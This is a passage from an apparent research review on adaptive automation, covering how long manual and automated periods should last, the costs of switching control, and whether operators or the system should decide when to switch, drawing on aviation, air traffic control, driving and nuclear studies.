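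People also have to wear the equipment. Bailey and colleagues prepared each participant's scalp with rubbing alcohol and gel before attaching the electrodes, which would be a nuisance before every shift. Mehta and Parasuraman warned that some workers may not want to wear sensors, although they expected dry electrodes and wireless caps to reduce the problem.

An eye tracker can sit on the desk, as it did for the Italian controllers. In a feasibility study described by O'Hara and Higgins, Imants and de Greef (2014) tested whether eye movements could identify both a controller's current task and workload. Some measures identified the task and others tracked workload, but none did both, and the researchers did not use them to trigger a switch. Eye tracking is also limited because, as with the automated gauges, people can look straight at a fault without noticing it.

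## What does a switch cost, and how long should each period last?

The person has to adjust each time a task switches between manual and automated control, however the system decides when to switch. Ten seconds of adjusting hardly matters if switches come once an hour, but if adjusting takes half a minute and switches come every minute, the person spends half the time adjusting. The best length for a manual or automated period therefore depends partly on how much a switch disrupts the person and how long the disruption lasts.

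Switching a task between automated and manual control can cause three problems. The handover may disturb the work for a few seconds, for instance because the aircraft drifts while the pilot reaches for the joystick. The pilot's workload may then stay high for a while as he assesses the situation and fits the task in with his others, even if his steering looks normal. And if software has been doing the task for hours or longer, he may do it worse than before because he is out of practice. Lack of practice matters only when the task returns to the pilot, but the other two problems can follow a switch in either direction.

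These three problems need different measurements, so an experiment that looks for one can easily miss the other two. A disturbance lasting a few seconds shows up only in data recorded during those seconds. A rise in workload may leave performance unchanged, so researchers ask people to rate their workload or measure physical signs such as pupil size. To find loss of practice, they have the same people do the task by hand before and after a long automated period.

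### Ten minutes by hand, ten automated, ten by hand

Parasuraman and colleagues looked for a cost of returning to manual control in an experiment for the Navy's programme. They described it in full in a 1991 report and briefly in a 1992 one. The design and several of the figures are identical, so the two reports almost certainly cover the same 24 people and shouldn't count as two findings.

The participants, mostly students, practised the three cockpit tasks for five minutes and then worked four 30-minute sessions over two days. In each session, they did all three tasks by hand for the first and last ten minutes. During the middle ten, software took over tracking for six people, the gauges for another six and the fuel for a third six. The remaining six never used automation and spent that time on an unrelated reaction-time task.

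The software made no serious errors, but it was sometimes slow, for example taking ten seconds instead of four to correct a gauge. Participants had to keep a mental count of these lapses, and the experimenters asked for it after two of the four sessions. Participants noticed about 40% of the lapses overall, and the share rose from roughly 30% after the first session to nearly 60% after the last. Parasuraman and colleagues thought it rose because people had probably learned to expect the question.

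While the software did one task, people did the other two better. Averaged over the four sessions, their tracking error was 16% smaller, and they responded to the gauges in 2.9 seconds instead of 3.6. But the gains were statistically reliable only in the first session. With practice, people got better at doing all three tasks by hand but improved little at working alongside the automation. The researchers suggested training people specifically to supervise automation, since practice alone had not maintained the benefit.

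The same figures show that when beginners get a task back, they do worse on their other tasks for as long as the manual period lasts, even if the switch itself causes no trouble. For people with an hour or more of practice, this loss was too small for the experiment to detect.

Returning to manual control had no detectable cost either. The table compares the ten minutes before the automated period with the ten minutes after it.

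| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Tracking error (lower is better) | 135.4 | 127.9 |
| Time to respond to a gauge | 3.79 s | 3.47 s |
| Gauge malfunctions caught | 86.2% | 83.1% |
| Error in fuel level (lower is better) | 464 | 443 |

None of the differences is significant. Three of the four measures improved, and the fourth, detection, fell by 3 percentage points. Each person faced only four malfunctions in ten minutes, so the drop amounts to 12 more misses in 384 malfunctions.

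These averages are good evidence that ten minutes of automation doesn't make people much worse over the next ten minutes, but they are weak evidence about the first half-minute. If a participant's tracking error doubled for 30 seconds after the task came back, the ten-minute average would rise by only 5%. Improvement with practice could easily hide a rise that small, because the "after" period always came 20 minutes later than the "before" period. The averages also seem to include the six people who never used automation, which would make any harm from the switch look smaller.

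The control group could have separated the effect of practice from the effect of automation. Parasuraman and colleagues say in the brief report that the other groups did not differ significantly from it. But with six people in each group, the experiment could reliably detect only differences of about 1.6 standard deviations or more between two groups, by the formula used earlier.

### The first half-minute

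Rowan's 2023 dissertation at the Naval Postgraduate School, *Model-Based Assessment of Adaptive Automation's Unintended Consequences*, examined the moments around each switch. Rowan ran three experiments with 40 people each, using the newer version of the task battery. Participants in the first experiment steered by hand throughout, so only the other two provide evidence about switching.

In the third experiment, participants worked for 20 minutes without a break. The tracking task switched between manual and automatic control after 5, 10 and 15 minutes. The other tasks were light for half of the run and heavy for the other half. Rowan measured participants' pupils, which tend to widen with mental effort.

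Rowan found that participants' pupils were wider in the 5, 15 or 30 seconds after a switch than in the same length of time before it. Over 60 seconds or more, the difference was no longer significant. Rowan concluded that a switch can raise workload for up to 30 seconds, even when it is meant to reduce workload. Automation did reduce workload in the longer run, since participants rated theirs at 37 out of 100 on average with automatic tracking and 51 with manual tracking.

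The 30-second figure is rough. An average over 30 seconds includes the first few seconds, so a short burst of effort can raise it. Suppose a switch widens the pupils by 0.06 mm for 15 seconds and then has no effect. The average rise is 0.03 mm over 30 seconds and 0.015 mm over 60 seconds, so an experimenter could detect it in the shorter window and miss it in the longer one. The effect could therefore have lasted much less than 30 seconds. It could also have lasted longer, because the 60-second results were not far from significance (p = 0.10 for the left eye and 0.08 for the right).

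Pupils may also widen in response to any noticeable event. In the same experiment, participants' pupils widened by about 0.05 mm after a radio message. In the first experiment, this happened even when the message was for another aircraft. Rowan's system announced each mode with several visible or audible signals, so participants' pupils may have widened because of the signals rather than the work of taking over a task. The amount of other work also changed at some of the switches in tracking mode.

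The other measurements do not confirm that switching has a lasting negative effect. Performance scores did not differ significantly between the 30 seconds before a switch and the 30 seconds after it, although the software scored performance only in five-second blocks. Participants also rated their workload 30 seconds before and after each switch. But the differences Rowan reports are between manual and automatic tracking and between light and heavy work, so they don't show that the switch itself felt demanding.

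Rowan then added a "state transition" to a computer model that predicts workload. This raised the predicted average workload over the 20 minutes by 1.1 to 2.3 points, from about 29. The increase depends on the model's default values for how demanding a state transition is, so it isn't an independent estimate of how much workload a switch adds.

More worryingly, some people did not know which mode they were in. In the third experiment, 15 of the 40 participants failed to notice immediately that automatic tracking had begun, even though the system provided six signals and they had received extra training on them. In the second experiment, six people misread the mode and so got no relief from the automation. Rowan suggests that steering took up the attention they needed to notice the change.

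A pilot who doesn't notice that automation has started wastes some effort steering when the automation is already doing it. Missing the start of a manual period could be much worse, because nobody is then watching the gauges. The signal that returns a task to the pilot therefore needs to be harder to miss than the signal that hands it to the automation.

### Pilots who switched every few minutes

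Professional pilots may find switching easier than students do. In *Task partitioning effects in semi-automated human–machine system performance* (Hancock, 2013), 12 pilots flew a simulator while monitoring lights and gauges and searching the ground for targets. They alternated between three four-minute trials done entirely by hand and two six-minute trials with automated help on the targets.

The pilots' steering, response times to the gauges and targeting did not change significantly from one manual trial to the next, so two periods of automation of a few minutes each did not detectably harm their manual performance. But the pilots were nearly perfect at monitoring and targeting from the start, which left little room to measure any change. They also had a pause to prepare for the next mode while they rated their workload after each trial, unlike a pilot who gets a task back during a busy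 approach.

Hancock nevertheless regards handover costs as the main problem with cycling a task between person and machine over the long term, though he thinks cycling might work well if designers could make the handover completely smooth. His group had studied cycling since the 1990s. *Pilot performance and preference for cycles of automation in adaptive function allocation* (Scallen, Duley and Hancock, 1994) considered both how pilots performed and which cycles they preferred.

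### After two hours with an automated aid

Loss of practice should take longer to develop than a handover disturbance, so experiments with ten-minute automated periods are unlikely to find it. Manzey and colleagues tested a two-hour automated period, using the simulated life-support system in which people diagnose and repair faults. Their 56 engineering students trained for a day and then worked through five 40-minute blocks. Everyone worked by hand in the first and last blocks. In the middle three, 14 students continued by hand and the other 42 had one of three aids. The simplest aid identified the fault, the next also listed the steps for dealing with it, and the most automated also carried out those steps once the student confirmed its plan.

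After the aids were removed, the students diagnosed faults about as accurately as in the first block, and faster. The only sign of lost skill was in how long the oxygen level stayed out of range during a fault. Students who had used the two simpler aids controlled it considerably better than at the start, while those who had used the most automated aid did slightly worse. The difference between the two trends was significant, but it appeared on one of three measures, after the researchers had pooled the two simpler aids, and they call the evidence weak.

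Still, the pattern of decline fits a loss of practice. Only students with the most automated aid had gone two hours without controlling the oxygen themselves, because the aid did it for them. While it was running, they also issued the correct repair order faster, in 21 seconds on average compared with 28 for students with the simpler aids. They reported the steepest rise in workload when it stopped.

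Other evidence points the opposite way. Manzey and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Lorenz and colleagues (2002), in which people handled the return to manual control better after using an aid that acted by itself unless they vetoed it. Those people had spent more time checking the aid's diagnoses, which may have kept them familiar with the system. But the two versions of the aid put people under different time pressure, so the result is hard to interpret.

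If people lose practice only at what the machine does for them, a designer could leave them part of the task throughout instead of returning all of it at intervals. Manzey and colleagues cite several studies, including Kaber and Endsley (2004), that found such intermediate automation helped people maintain their awareness and skills. Hancock's results offer some support too, since pilots responded to the gauges in 3.3 seconds when the computer found the targets and they released the weapons, and in 3.8 seconds when the computer did both. But neither time differed significantly from their manual performance, so this is at most a reason to prefer partial to full automation.

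Keeping part of the task does not guarantee that people will catch the machine's errors. The aids made their first wrong diagnosis at the end of the third block in which students used them, and 18 of the 42 students with an aid accepted it. Only one of the 14 students without an aid got that fault wrong. The mistake was about as common with the simplest aid, whose users still planned and carried out every repair, as with the most automated one. Most of the 18 had looked at all the readings needed to discover the error. Every student with an aid had used it for about the same time, so the experiment doesn't show whether shorter automated periods would have helped.

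### Predicting a poor return

The right length may also vary from person to person and from hour to hour. In *Return-to-Manual Performance can be Predicted Before Automation Fails*, Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues (2022) tested whether people's own ratings could predict when they were about to do badly. Participants did simulated air traffic control with software that detected and resolved conflicts between aircraft. The software sometimes missed a conflict, which participants then had to handle themselves. They periodically rated their workload, fatigue and trust in the automation.

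When people's trust rose above their own average, they responded more slowly to the next missed conflict, but only if they were at least as trusting as the average participant. Workload ratings did not predict response speed. Surprisingly, people who were less tired than the average participant responded faster when they became more tired than usual.

The result on trust suggests that a system could shorten an automated period when an operator's trust in the software is growing. But Griffiths and colleagues did not test such a system, and an operator who knows that a high trust rating will bring more work has a reason to give a low one. Workload had no effect, which adds to the doubts about using it as the signal for a manual period. Griffiths and colleagues also use "return to manual" more broadly than usual, because responding to a conflict that the software has missed includes noticing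 the failure.

### Why very short and very long periods fail

Very short periods fail because the person never finishes adjusting. If each switch disturbs people for s seconds and the average period lasts L seconds, they spend a share s/L of their time adjusting. With Rowan's 30 seconds, that share is 5% for ten-minute periods, 50% for one-minute periods and 100% for periods of 30 seconds or less. A designer who wants to limit it to 10% would need periods averaging at least five minutes, or 100 seconds if the disturbance really lasts ten seconds.

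This calculation assumes that people don't get used to rapid switching, but they might. In the first experiment by Bailey and colleagues, the autopilot ran for only about ten seconds at a time, and participants still caught most of the gauge software's misses. However, that experiment had no static-automation group for comparison.

Very long automated periods fail partly because people lose practice at the task, although two hours seem to do little damage. Any alertness they gained from the last manual period also fades. In the 1996 experiment, the gain in detection shrank from about 25 percentage points in the first ten minutes to about 20 over the following half-hour. If it kept shrinking by a constant proportion, it would halve about every hour. The average gain would be about 21 percentage points over a 40-minute automated period, 14 over two hours, 9 over four hours and 5 over an eight-hour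 shift.

These figures extend a 40-minute record from a small experiment to a whole working day, so they are only an illustration. Jones and Stader and colleagues found no gain after a manual period, so the true starting figure may be much lower. In this calculation, the two limits are far apart because the loss from switching falls to a few percent once periods last ten minutes, while the benefit fades over hours. If manual periods work at all, automated periods of half an hour to two hours avoid most of the switching loss and most of the fading.

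The manual period has to be long enough for the person to settle in and still do some ordinary monitoring. If settling in takes 30 seconds, a two-minute period leaves 90 seconds for monitoring. The period may also need to be long enough to contain several faults, if people learn from responding to them. But every extra minute of manual control takes attention away from other work.

### The lengths that researchers have tested

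Experimenters have used periods from a few seconds to two hours, but they have measured very different things.

| Study | Time by hand | Time automated | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bailey and colleagues | Varied with brain signals | About 10 seconds at a time | No significant difference in failures caught between people's own and a partner's switches |
| Lyu and colleagues | 2 minutes, twice | 10 to 18 minutes | Steadier flying after an engine failure, and more glances at the instruments |
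| Hancock | 4 minutes | 6 minutes | Manual performance steady across trials |
| Rowan | 5 minutes | 5 minutes | Wider pupils for up to 30 seconds after a switch, with no loss of performance |
| Jones | 5 minutes | About 20 minutes | No better detection of failures once the software resumed |
| Parasuraman and colleagues, manual-automated-manual | 10 minutes | 10 minutes | Early benefit to the other tasks, and no lasting cost on return |
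| Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy, 1996 | 10 minutes | 40 minutes before and after | Better detection of failures, fading over 40 minutes |
| Manzey and colleagues | 40 minutes | 2 hours, in three blocks | Slight loss of one skill with the most automated aid |

None of the experiments in the table compared two period lengths with everything else the same. The results for Rowan and Jones, for example, don't show that five minutes is long enough to avoid a loss of performance but too short to restore monitoring, because the participants in each did different things and the researchers measured different outcomes. The evidence on switching costs comes mostly from short, announced periods in a laboratory, where a participant who struggles for 20 seconds does no harm.

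O'Hara and Higgins's 2020 review for the US nuclear regulator found few guidelines for the detailed design of adaptive systems. A designer who has to choose now could start with at least five minutes in either mode and about an hour of automation between manual periods. The five-minute minimum would also prevent the rapid switching that a sensitive trigger can cause. Before relying on these settings, the designer should record performance second by second around each switch with the people who will do the job. Periods can be shorter if the switch disturbs performance for only five seconds, but five minutes is far too short if the disturbance lasts two minutes, as it might for a nuclear operator who has to read through a dozen displays before acting.

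## Should the system or the operator decide when to switch?

Designers must decide who starts the manual and automated periods, as well as how long they should last. The pilot starts them in adaptable automation, and the system does in adaptive automation. In other designs, the pilot and the system share the decision. The system either suggests a switch and waits for the pilot to agree, or switches by itself unless the pilot overrides it.

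### The case for each

A switch can't surprise the operator who chose it. The operator also knows things the system doesn't measure, for instance that the weather ahead will make the next ten minutes difficult. Berretta, Tausch and Glogowski (2025), in *Maybe adaptive (not adaptable) automation in production*, add the argument from work psychology that people need some control over how they do their jobs. They also cite Kidwell and colleagues (2012), who held that operator control can reduce complacency and improve monitoring but also raise workload.

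The main argument for letting the system decide is that choosing when to switch adds to the operator's workload. This probably explains why the autopilot button in the second experiment by Bailey and colleagues made people's other work worse. Choosing takes the most effort when the operator is busiest, and an incapacitated pilot can't choose at all.

Complacent pilots may be the least likely to start a manual period, even though they need one most. An overloaded pilot usually knows that he is overloaded, so he has a reason to ask for help. A complacent pilot has not noticed the failures he missed, so the software looks more reliable to him than it is, and he sees no reason to take the gauges back.

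### The US Army study

Vogl, Atchley and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation*, tested both system-controlled and pilot-controlled switching with 24 qualified US Army pilots, who averaged about 2,590 flight hours. They used the Army's version of the Multi-Attribute Task Battery, in which pilots steer, watch warning lights, manage fuel and answer radio calls. Software could take over any of the four tasks, and the researchers set it to score about 80% (85% on steering), about as well as a beginner or slightly better.

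A model estimated the pilot's workload from the current demands of the tasks. When the estimate rose above an upper limit, the system picked a task to automate, and when it fell below a lower limit, the system picked one to return to the pilot. With forced handover, the system made the change and the pilot could not prevent or reverse it. With voluntary handover, a switch on the screen turned red to suggest automating a task or green to suggest taking it back, and the pilot decided. Voluntary handover in this study therefore still relied on the system to detect when a change might help.

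The researchers also varied how much information the display gave about the system's decisions. In two of the four conditions, an extra panel showed the estimated workload and the limits that triggered a change, and let pilots adjust the system's decisions to some extent. In the other two, pilots saw only the switches. Each pilot worked for ten minutes in every condition, in varying order. The researchers froze the simulation at intervals to ask pilots about the situation, tracked their eyes, and collected ratings of workload and trust.

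Vogl and colleagues predicted that explanations and voluntary handover would each lower workload and improve situation awareness and trust. The table shows the effects they report on the combined measures of each outcome. The effect size η² runs from 0 to 1 and is roughly the share of the variation in pilots' scores that a factor accounts for, excluding consistent differences between pilots.

| Outcome | Explanatory display | Voluntary handover | Interaction of the two |
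|---|---|---|---|
| Workload | Higher (η² = 0.35, p = 0.002) | No reliable effect (η² = 0.07, p = 0.205) | η² = 0.29, p = 0.006 |
| Situation awareness | Lower (η² = 0.29, p = 0.005) | Higher (η² = 0.58, p < 0.001) | η² = 0.24, p = 0.012 |
| Trust | No reliable effect (η² = 0.11, p = 0.098) | Higher (η² = 0.34, p = 0.002) | η² = 0.10, p = 0.131 |

Vogl and colleagues conclude that voluntary handover without the extra panel works best, and that designers should reserve forced handover for emergencies. The averages for individual measures support only part of this advice.

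| Measure | No panel, forced | No panel, voluntary | Panel, forced | Panel, voluntary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehension questions (0 to 1) | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.57 | 0.82 |
| Questions about current readings (0 to 1) | 0.62 | 0.51 | 0.66 | 0.60 |
| Questions about what comes next (0 to 1) | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.72 | 0.54 |
| Radio task score | 48 | 62 | 41 | 77 |
| Multitasking efficiency (higher is better) | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.83 |
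| Workload rating after the block (0 to 100) | 61.1 | 61.8 | 62.2 | 59.9 |
| Share of looking time on the fuel task while automated | 18% | 12% | 33% | 14% |

The benefit to comprehension is large and appears with both displays. One comprehension question asked which tasks had been automated in the previous round, which a pilot who has just approved a switch is likely to remember. Knowing this is still useful, since many people in Rowan's experiments did not notice that automation had started. But pilots with voluntary handover did worse on questions about current readings (p = 0.020), perhaps because considering the suggestions took attention from the displays. Their clearest improvement in performance was on the radio task, where they did much better.

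The result on trust is harder to interpret. Pilots who had agreed to the switch spent less time looking at the fuel task while software handled it, but the difference was only just reliable (p = 0.049). No other individual measure, including trust ratings, differed reliably between forced and voluntary handover. Vogl and colleagues interpret less looking as better-calibrated trust. It could equally be a sign of complacency, since the software was far from perfect and they report no measure of whether pilots caught its mistakes.

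The evidence that explanations raise workload is weaker than the effect size suggests. Among the individual measures, only multitasking efficiency and the warning-light score differed reliably between displays, and the averages for both were better with the panel. Pilots' own workload ratings were nearly the same with either display. Pilots also did better with the panel on questions about what comes next, although the report states the opposite. The combined workload score may have been reversed, because the researchers condensed their ten workload measures with principal components analysis, in which the direction of each component is arbitrary. Until someone resolves the discrepancy, designers have little reason to hide explanations from pilots.

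The study also did not test whether manual periods restore failure detection. Tasks returned to manual control when the estimated workload was low, within ten-minute blocks, and the study had no condition with static automation. Its evidence is about how pilots experience a switch and keep track of it.

### Suggestions and commands

Two older studies also favour consulting the operator. In Clamann's master's thesis, *The Effects of Levels of Invocation Authority on Adaptive Automation* (2003), 40 novices did an air traffic control task while monitoring gauges. Their gauge monitoring indicated their workload and triggered the switches. The computer suggested each switch in one trial and imposed it in the other.

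During automated periods, people controlled traffic significantly better when the computer had only suggested the switch. Clamann expected suggestions to do harm when the automation helped with analysis or decisions, because weighing a suggestion takes effort, but found no evidence that they did. The improvement during automated periods does not show how well people worked by hand after a task was returned to them.

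*Effects of Selected Task Performance Criteria at Initiating Adaptive Task Reallocations* (Montgomery, 2001), a NASA study, examined a simpler problem with imposed switches, which is that people forget whether they or the computer is doing the task. Seventeen students kept the water in two reservoirs between set limits, watched four gauges and clicked on a bar whenever it turned red. In one condition, students decided when to hand the gauges to the computer and when to take them back. In others, the computer took over the gauges when performance fell, and either the student or the computer switched them back to manual control.

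Montgomery counted how often students responded to the gauges while the software was handling them. Students who turned the automation on and off themselves responded on 1.4% of the automated display updates. The rate was 6.1% when the computer started the automation and the student ended it, and 9.4% when the computer did both.

In a second experiment with 18 students, the computer sounded a tone when it was time to switch in either direction, and the student pressed the key. If the student ignored the tone, the mode display changed colour at each further signal, from white through blue, green and yellow to red. Mistakes about the mode were no more common than when the computer only started the automation. Montgomery suggests that pressing the key helped students remember the mode. This is plausible, but the evidence comes partly from comparing two experiments with different students and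 somewhat different settings.

### What operators do with the choice

In Montgomery's first experiment, students left a task automated for longer when they had to take it back themselves. When the computer automated the gauges and students had to take them back, the gauges stayed automated for an average of 53 display updates, compared with 30 when the computer also returned them. This happened even though students earned points only for the gauges they reset by hand.

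Yet students who controlled both directions used the software for only 19 updates. They handled 86% of gauge events, compared with 95% under the computer-started automation that considered all their tasks, though the software's work contributed to the second figure. A simple explanation for both results is that people tend to leave a task where it is, so they are slow to automate a manual task and slow to take back an automated one.

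People in larger samples were also reluctant to switch. *How operators make use of wide-choice adaptable automation* (2017) combines five experiments in which 154 people supervised a simulated work environment and could choose among up to six levels of automation. About 95% of them used one level more than half the time, usually one in the middle of the range. Most switched rarely and in small steps. Allocation can therefore be nearly static in practice even when people can switch at any time.

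In another experiment with adaptable automation, operators seldom changed the level of automation and still became complacent when the system was highly reliable. This counts against Kidwell and colleagues' hope that control over the automation would keep people alert.

Operators seem able to cope with choosing the level of automation themselves, even under stress. Researchers in Switzerland trained 36 people for three hours on a simulation of a highly automated industrial process, then tested them for four hours in noise and in quiet. One group chose the level itself. In the second group, events triggered the changes, and in the third, the person's own performance did. No group performed clearly better than the others, but people who chose for themselves managed the system more actively and felt more confident. The group with the performance trigger reported more workload, fatigue and anxiety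 than the other two.

If the groups were equal, each had only 12 people, so the experiment could reliably detect only differences of about 1.1 standard deviations or more. Still, there is no sign that having to choose overwhelmed people. Another experiment, with 60 people on a similar simulation, compared free, prompted and forced choice. All three reduced the harm from noise, partly because people chose more automation when it was noisy. Forced choice had a marginal advantage, which may be a reason to ask operators for a decision instead of just allowing one.

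Berretta and colleagues also found no method that was best overall when 27 people assembled gearboxes with a robot. Production was fastest when the robot adjusted its speed to how close the person was, but people who set the speed with buttons felt more autonomy and rated the work as more demanding. Changing a robot's speed is a much smaller change than handing over a task, so these results are only loosely relevant to returning tasks to manual control.

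### Automatic switching with an override

Li, Sarter and colleagues (2013), in *Supporting Human-Automation Collaboration Through Dynamic Function Allocation*, designed a hybrid approach for people operating a simulated robotic arm. The system chose the level of automation by default, but operators could override it when they saw a need and had the time. This way, busy operators don't have to choose, but they keep the final say.

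Li and colleagues compared the hybrid with fixed allocation, purely adaptive switching and purely adaptable switching. In routine scenarios, the hybrid improved performance and lowered workload, and operators preferred it to the fixed and adaptive designs. But Li and colleagues attribute these benefits mainly to operators' excessive use of high levels of automation. More automation may be acceptable when an operator needs relief, but a designer who wants operators to do the task by hand now and then should expect them to use an override to avoid it.

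### Matching the decision to the aim

When the aim is to relieve overload, the operator's judgement is valuable because he can feel when he has too much to do. But he may be too busy to look for the right control, so the system should offer to take over a task and let him accept with a single action. Where a few seconds matter, it can take over by default and let him cancel. The system can reasonably force the handover when he doesn't respond and waiting would be dangerous. Montgomery's results suggest that the system should also prompt him to take the task back afterwards.

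If the aim is to counter complacency, the system should decide that a manual period will happen, because the operator can't be expected to notice that he needs one. He can choose the moment, since a manual period is rarely urgent. For example, the system could announce after an hour that the gauges are due to return to manual control, let the pilot accept them at any point in the next ten minutes, and then return them if he hasn't. In an emergency he could postpone the switch further, but not cancel it. This keeps the benefit of having the operator agree to a switch and makes a switch at a bad moment unlikely.

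Letting pilots refuse manual periods could remove much of the benefit. Suppose manual periods are due every hour, each raises detection by 26 percentage points at first, and the gain halves every hour, roughly as in the earlier illustration. A pilot who accepts every period gains about 19 points on average. A pilot who accepts one in four at random gains about 8. The average would probably be lower still for a complacent pilot, who has less reason to accept.

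Ways of dividing the decision to switch between the system and the operator remain largely untested for manual periods. Montgomery found essentially no benefit from returning tasks when workload was low, but noted that monitoring periods of under ten minutes were probably too short for attention to decline. The closest test is the Navy experiment that let one group refuse the manual period, but its results were preliminary and it had no control group.

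## Does adaptive allocation beat fixed allocation outside the laboratory?

Nobody appears to have compared adaptive with fixed allocation in a system that people use every day. Many experiments have tested students on desktop simulations, and far fewer have tested professionals in simulators. A few working systems let tasks pass between people and automation, and airline pilots sometimes fly by hand, but there is no matched group under fixed allocation to compare them with.

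| Setting | How much evidence | Compared with static allocation? | Did anyone count missed automation failures? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students and other novices on desktop simulations | Dozens of experiments | Often | In a few, including the 1996 experiment and the two that found no adaptive recovery |
| Professionals in simulators or on the task battery | About ten small studies, most with 8 to 24 people | Sometimes | In the early experiments with pilots |
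| Systems in service | A few nuclear control systems, and manual flying at airlines | No | No |

### Students at desktop computers

Much of the evidence is at the first level, as O'Hara and Higgins's 2020 review for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) shows. They examined whether adaptive automation would help nuclear plant operators. Their chapter on normal operations describes 26 experiments. They report that the participants were students in 16 of these, other novices in two, experienced drivers in two and trainee operators of a simulated chemical plant in one. They don't say who took part in the other five. In the only nuclear task, graduate students performed a simulated reactor shutdown. Real operators are highly trained, work in crews and use far more complicated equipment, so O'Hara and Higgins warn that the findings ultimately need confirming with professionals in real settings.

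In these experiments, adaptive allocation often did better than static allocation, but not always. O'Hara and Higgins report that image analysis was better with adaptive than with static automation in both of Calhoun and colleagues' experiments with simulated uncrewed aircraft. In a third experiment, by de Visser and Parasuraman (2011), automation that came on only when there were many vehicles to control did not improve target detection compared with permanent automation, but it did lower workload and improve situation awareness.

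Two related experiments had different results. Cosenzo and colleagues (2010) had students look for threats while supervising a simulated ground vehicle. When the number of targets rose, threat detection suffered less with adaptive than with static automation. In a follow-up, Reinerman-Jones and colleagues (2011) found that switching did harm when people were already busy, probably because it distracted them. Taylor and colleagues (2013) offer a partial explanation for the difference. In their experiment, adaptive help beat static help only when it suited the kind of mental work the task required. Otherwise it was much less effective and sometimes raised workload.

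Cabrall, Stapel and colleagues (2020), in *Redesigning Today's Driving Automation Toward Adaptive Backup Control*, divided 91 university students into seven groups for an experiment in a driving simulator. Two groups supervised a car that drove itself. Four drove by hand, and automation took over when an eye tracker indicated that the driver had been looking away from the road for too long. In two of those four, it took over only if the car was also about to leave its lane or hit something. The last group drove without automation. All the students also did a memory task on a laptop beside the simulator.

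The students who supervised the automation were more distracted and more often failed to respond to hazards than those who drove, with or without the backup. This fits the idea that people attend better to a task when they are doing it. But each drive lasted less than three minutes on a desktop simulator with a gaming wheel, and the automation always drove straight through the two obstacles. A software fault doubled the intended time limits for looking away and looking back. The backup also differed from a manual period, which gives work to the person, because it took work away from drivers who were failing at it.

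The regulator's long review provides little evidence on manual periods. O'Hara and Higgins don't count switches on a fixed schedule as adaptive automation, because nothing about the operator or the plant triggers them. They still discuss several experiments with scheduled switches and conclude that experience with different levels of automation is useful. They found only one test of whether adaptive automation helps people deal with automation failures, the 1996 experiment by Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy, and they call the support "quite limited". It is weaker than they knew, because Jones and Stader and colleagues had already published experiments that found no recovery.

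### Professionals in simulators

The best-known comparison with professionals is a study of military air traffic controllers by Hilburn, Jorna, Byrne and Parasuraman (1997). The controllers had a decision aid that recommended descent paths for arriving aircraft. In the adaptive condition, they had the aid when traffic was heavy and worked without it when traffic was light. The researchers compared this with having the aid all the time or at other times. Judging by pupil size and heart-rate variability, the adaptive arrangement was better for controllers' workload.

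This study is more relevant to manual periods than most studies of overload, because the controllers got the work back whenever traffic was light. At busy moments, the adaptive aid and the permanent aid gave controllers the same tool, so any advantage of the adaptive aid must come from the quiet periods or their after-effects. But the benefit was lower workload, and a less strained controller may or may not be better at noticing a bad recommendation.

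The US Army's Rotorcraft Pilot's Associate was a much larger project. In the 1990s, the Army and its contractors developed software for attack helicopters that estimated what the two crew members were trying to do and adjusted the cockpit to match. It could change what the displays showed and reassign tasks among the pilot, the co-pilot and the computer. Army crews flew simulated combat missions both with the associate and in an advanced cockpit without it. They reported lower workload with the associate and generally found its behaviour useful.

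This shows that military crews can work with a system that reassigns tasks during a demanding mission. But the benefit may have come from the planning aids and better-organised information that the associate also gave them, so a fixed version with the same aids would have been a fairer comparison. The associate also wasn't designed to restore the crews' attention by returning automated work to them.

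Most of the other studies of professionals, such as the EEG experiments with air traffic controllers, also focused on workload or vigilance. The main exception is the early Navy work, which counted the failures that experienced pilots caught. But those pilots used the desktop battery, which is not a realistic task.

### Pooling the experiments

A meta-analysis by Johnson (2025), in *Teaming With Technology*, gives a more optimistic picture. Meta-analyses average the results of separate studies, usually giving more weight to the more precise ones. This one combined 35 studies published since 2000 and measured their results as Hedges' g. This is the difference between the adaptive and comparison conditions, divided by the standard deviation, with a small correction for sample size.

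| Outcome | Average effect (g) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Task performance | About 0.35 | 0.10 to 0.60 |
| Safety and failure management | About 0.30 | 0.05 to 0.55 |
| Workload (higher means less workload) | About 0.50 | 0.25 to 0.75 |

An effect of 0.35 means that the average person with adaptive automation did better than about 64% of people in the comparison condition, and an effect of 0.30 means about 62%. If failure detection varies between people with a standard deviation of 30 percentage points, an effect of 0.30 is a gain of 9 points, less than a third of the early gap after a manual period. The safety figure doesn't directly estimate that gain, though, because Johnson's safety outcomes also included situation awareness scores and recovery after failures.

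The estimates are rough. Johnson gives them as approximations, and all three confidence intervals extend exactly 0.25 on either side of the average. An interval's width depends on how many studies measured the outcome, how large they were and how much their results differed. Identical widths for performance, safety and workload are therefore unlikely, and the widths were probably coarsely rounded too. This matters most for safety, where an interval extending 0.31 on either side instead of 0.25 would include zero.

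A more serious problem is that Johnson combined comparisons with static automation and comparisons with manual control. As with the earlier tests of triggers, an advantage over manual control may show only that automation helps. Suppose half the studies in a meta-analysis found an average effect of 0.6 for adaptive automation over manual control, and the other half found no effect over static automation. The pooled effect would be 0.3, even though adaptive automation had no advantage over static automation.

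Johnson also counted operator-initiated switches as adaptive. Johnson did not report how much results varied between studies, so the average of 0.35 could reflect a modest benefit almost everywhere, or a large benefit in some places and harm in others. About half the studies found better task performance. Johnson reports that triggers based on the operator's state worked best and those based on performance worst, but gives no figures for the difference.

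It is also hard to check which studies the averages cover. The reference list has only 22 entries, some of them books and theoretical papers, and omits at least two studies that Johnson discusses by name. The starting year of 2000 excludes the 1996 experiment and the 1997 study of controllers, which are among the most relevant here.

The meta-analysis provides almost no evidence on whether adaptive automation preserves skill. None of the studies measured long-term skill retention. Two tested how well people did the task by hand after working with automation. One found no significant difference between adaptive and static automation, and the other suggested a slight decline after adaptive automation, because people had practised less.

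### Nuclear control rooms

O'Hara and Higgins found very few adaptive systems in commercial nuclear power. During normal operation of General Electric's Advanced Boiling Water Reactor, which began operating in Japan in the 1990s, operators can do the work themselves, do it with the control system's guidance, or let the system do it. Électricité de France built a prototype on a simulator that let operators choose how much of each procedure to automate, but no one published an empirical evaluation of it.

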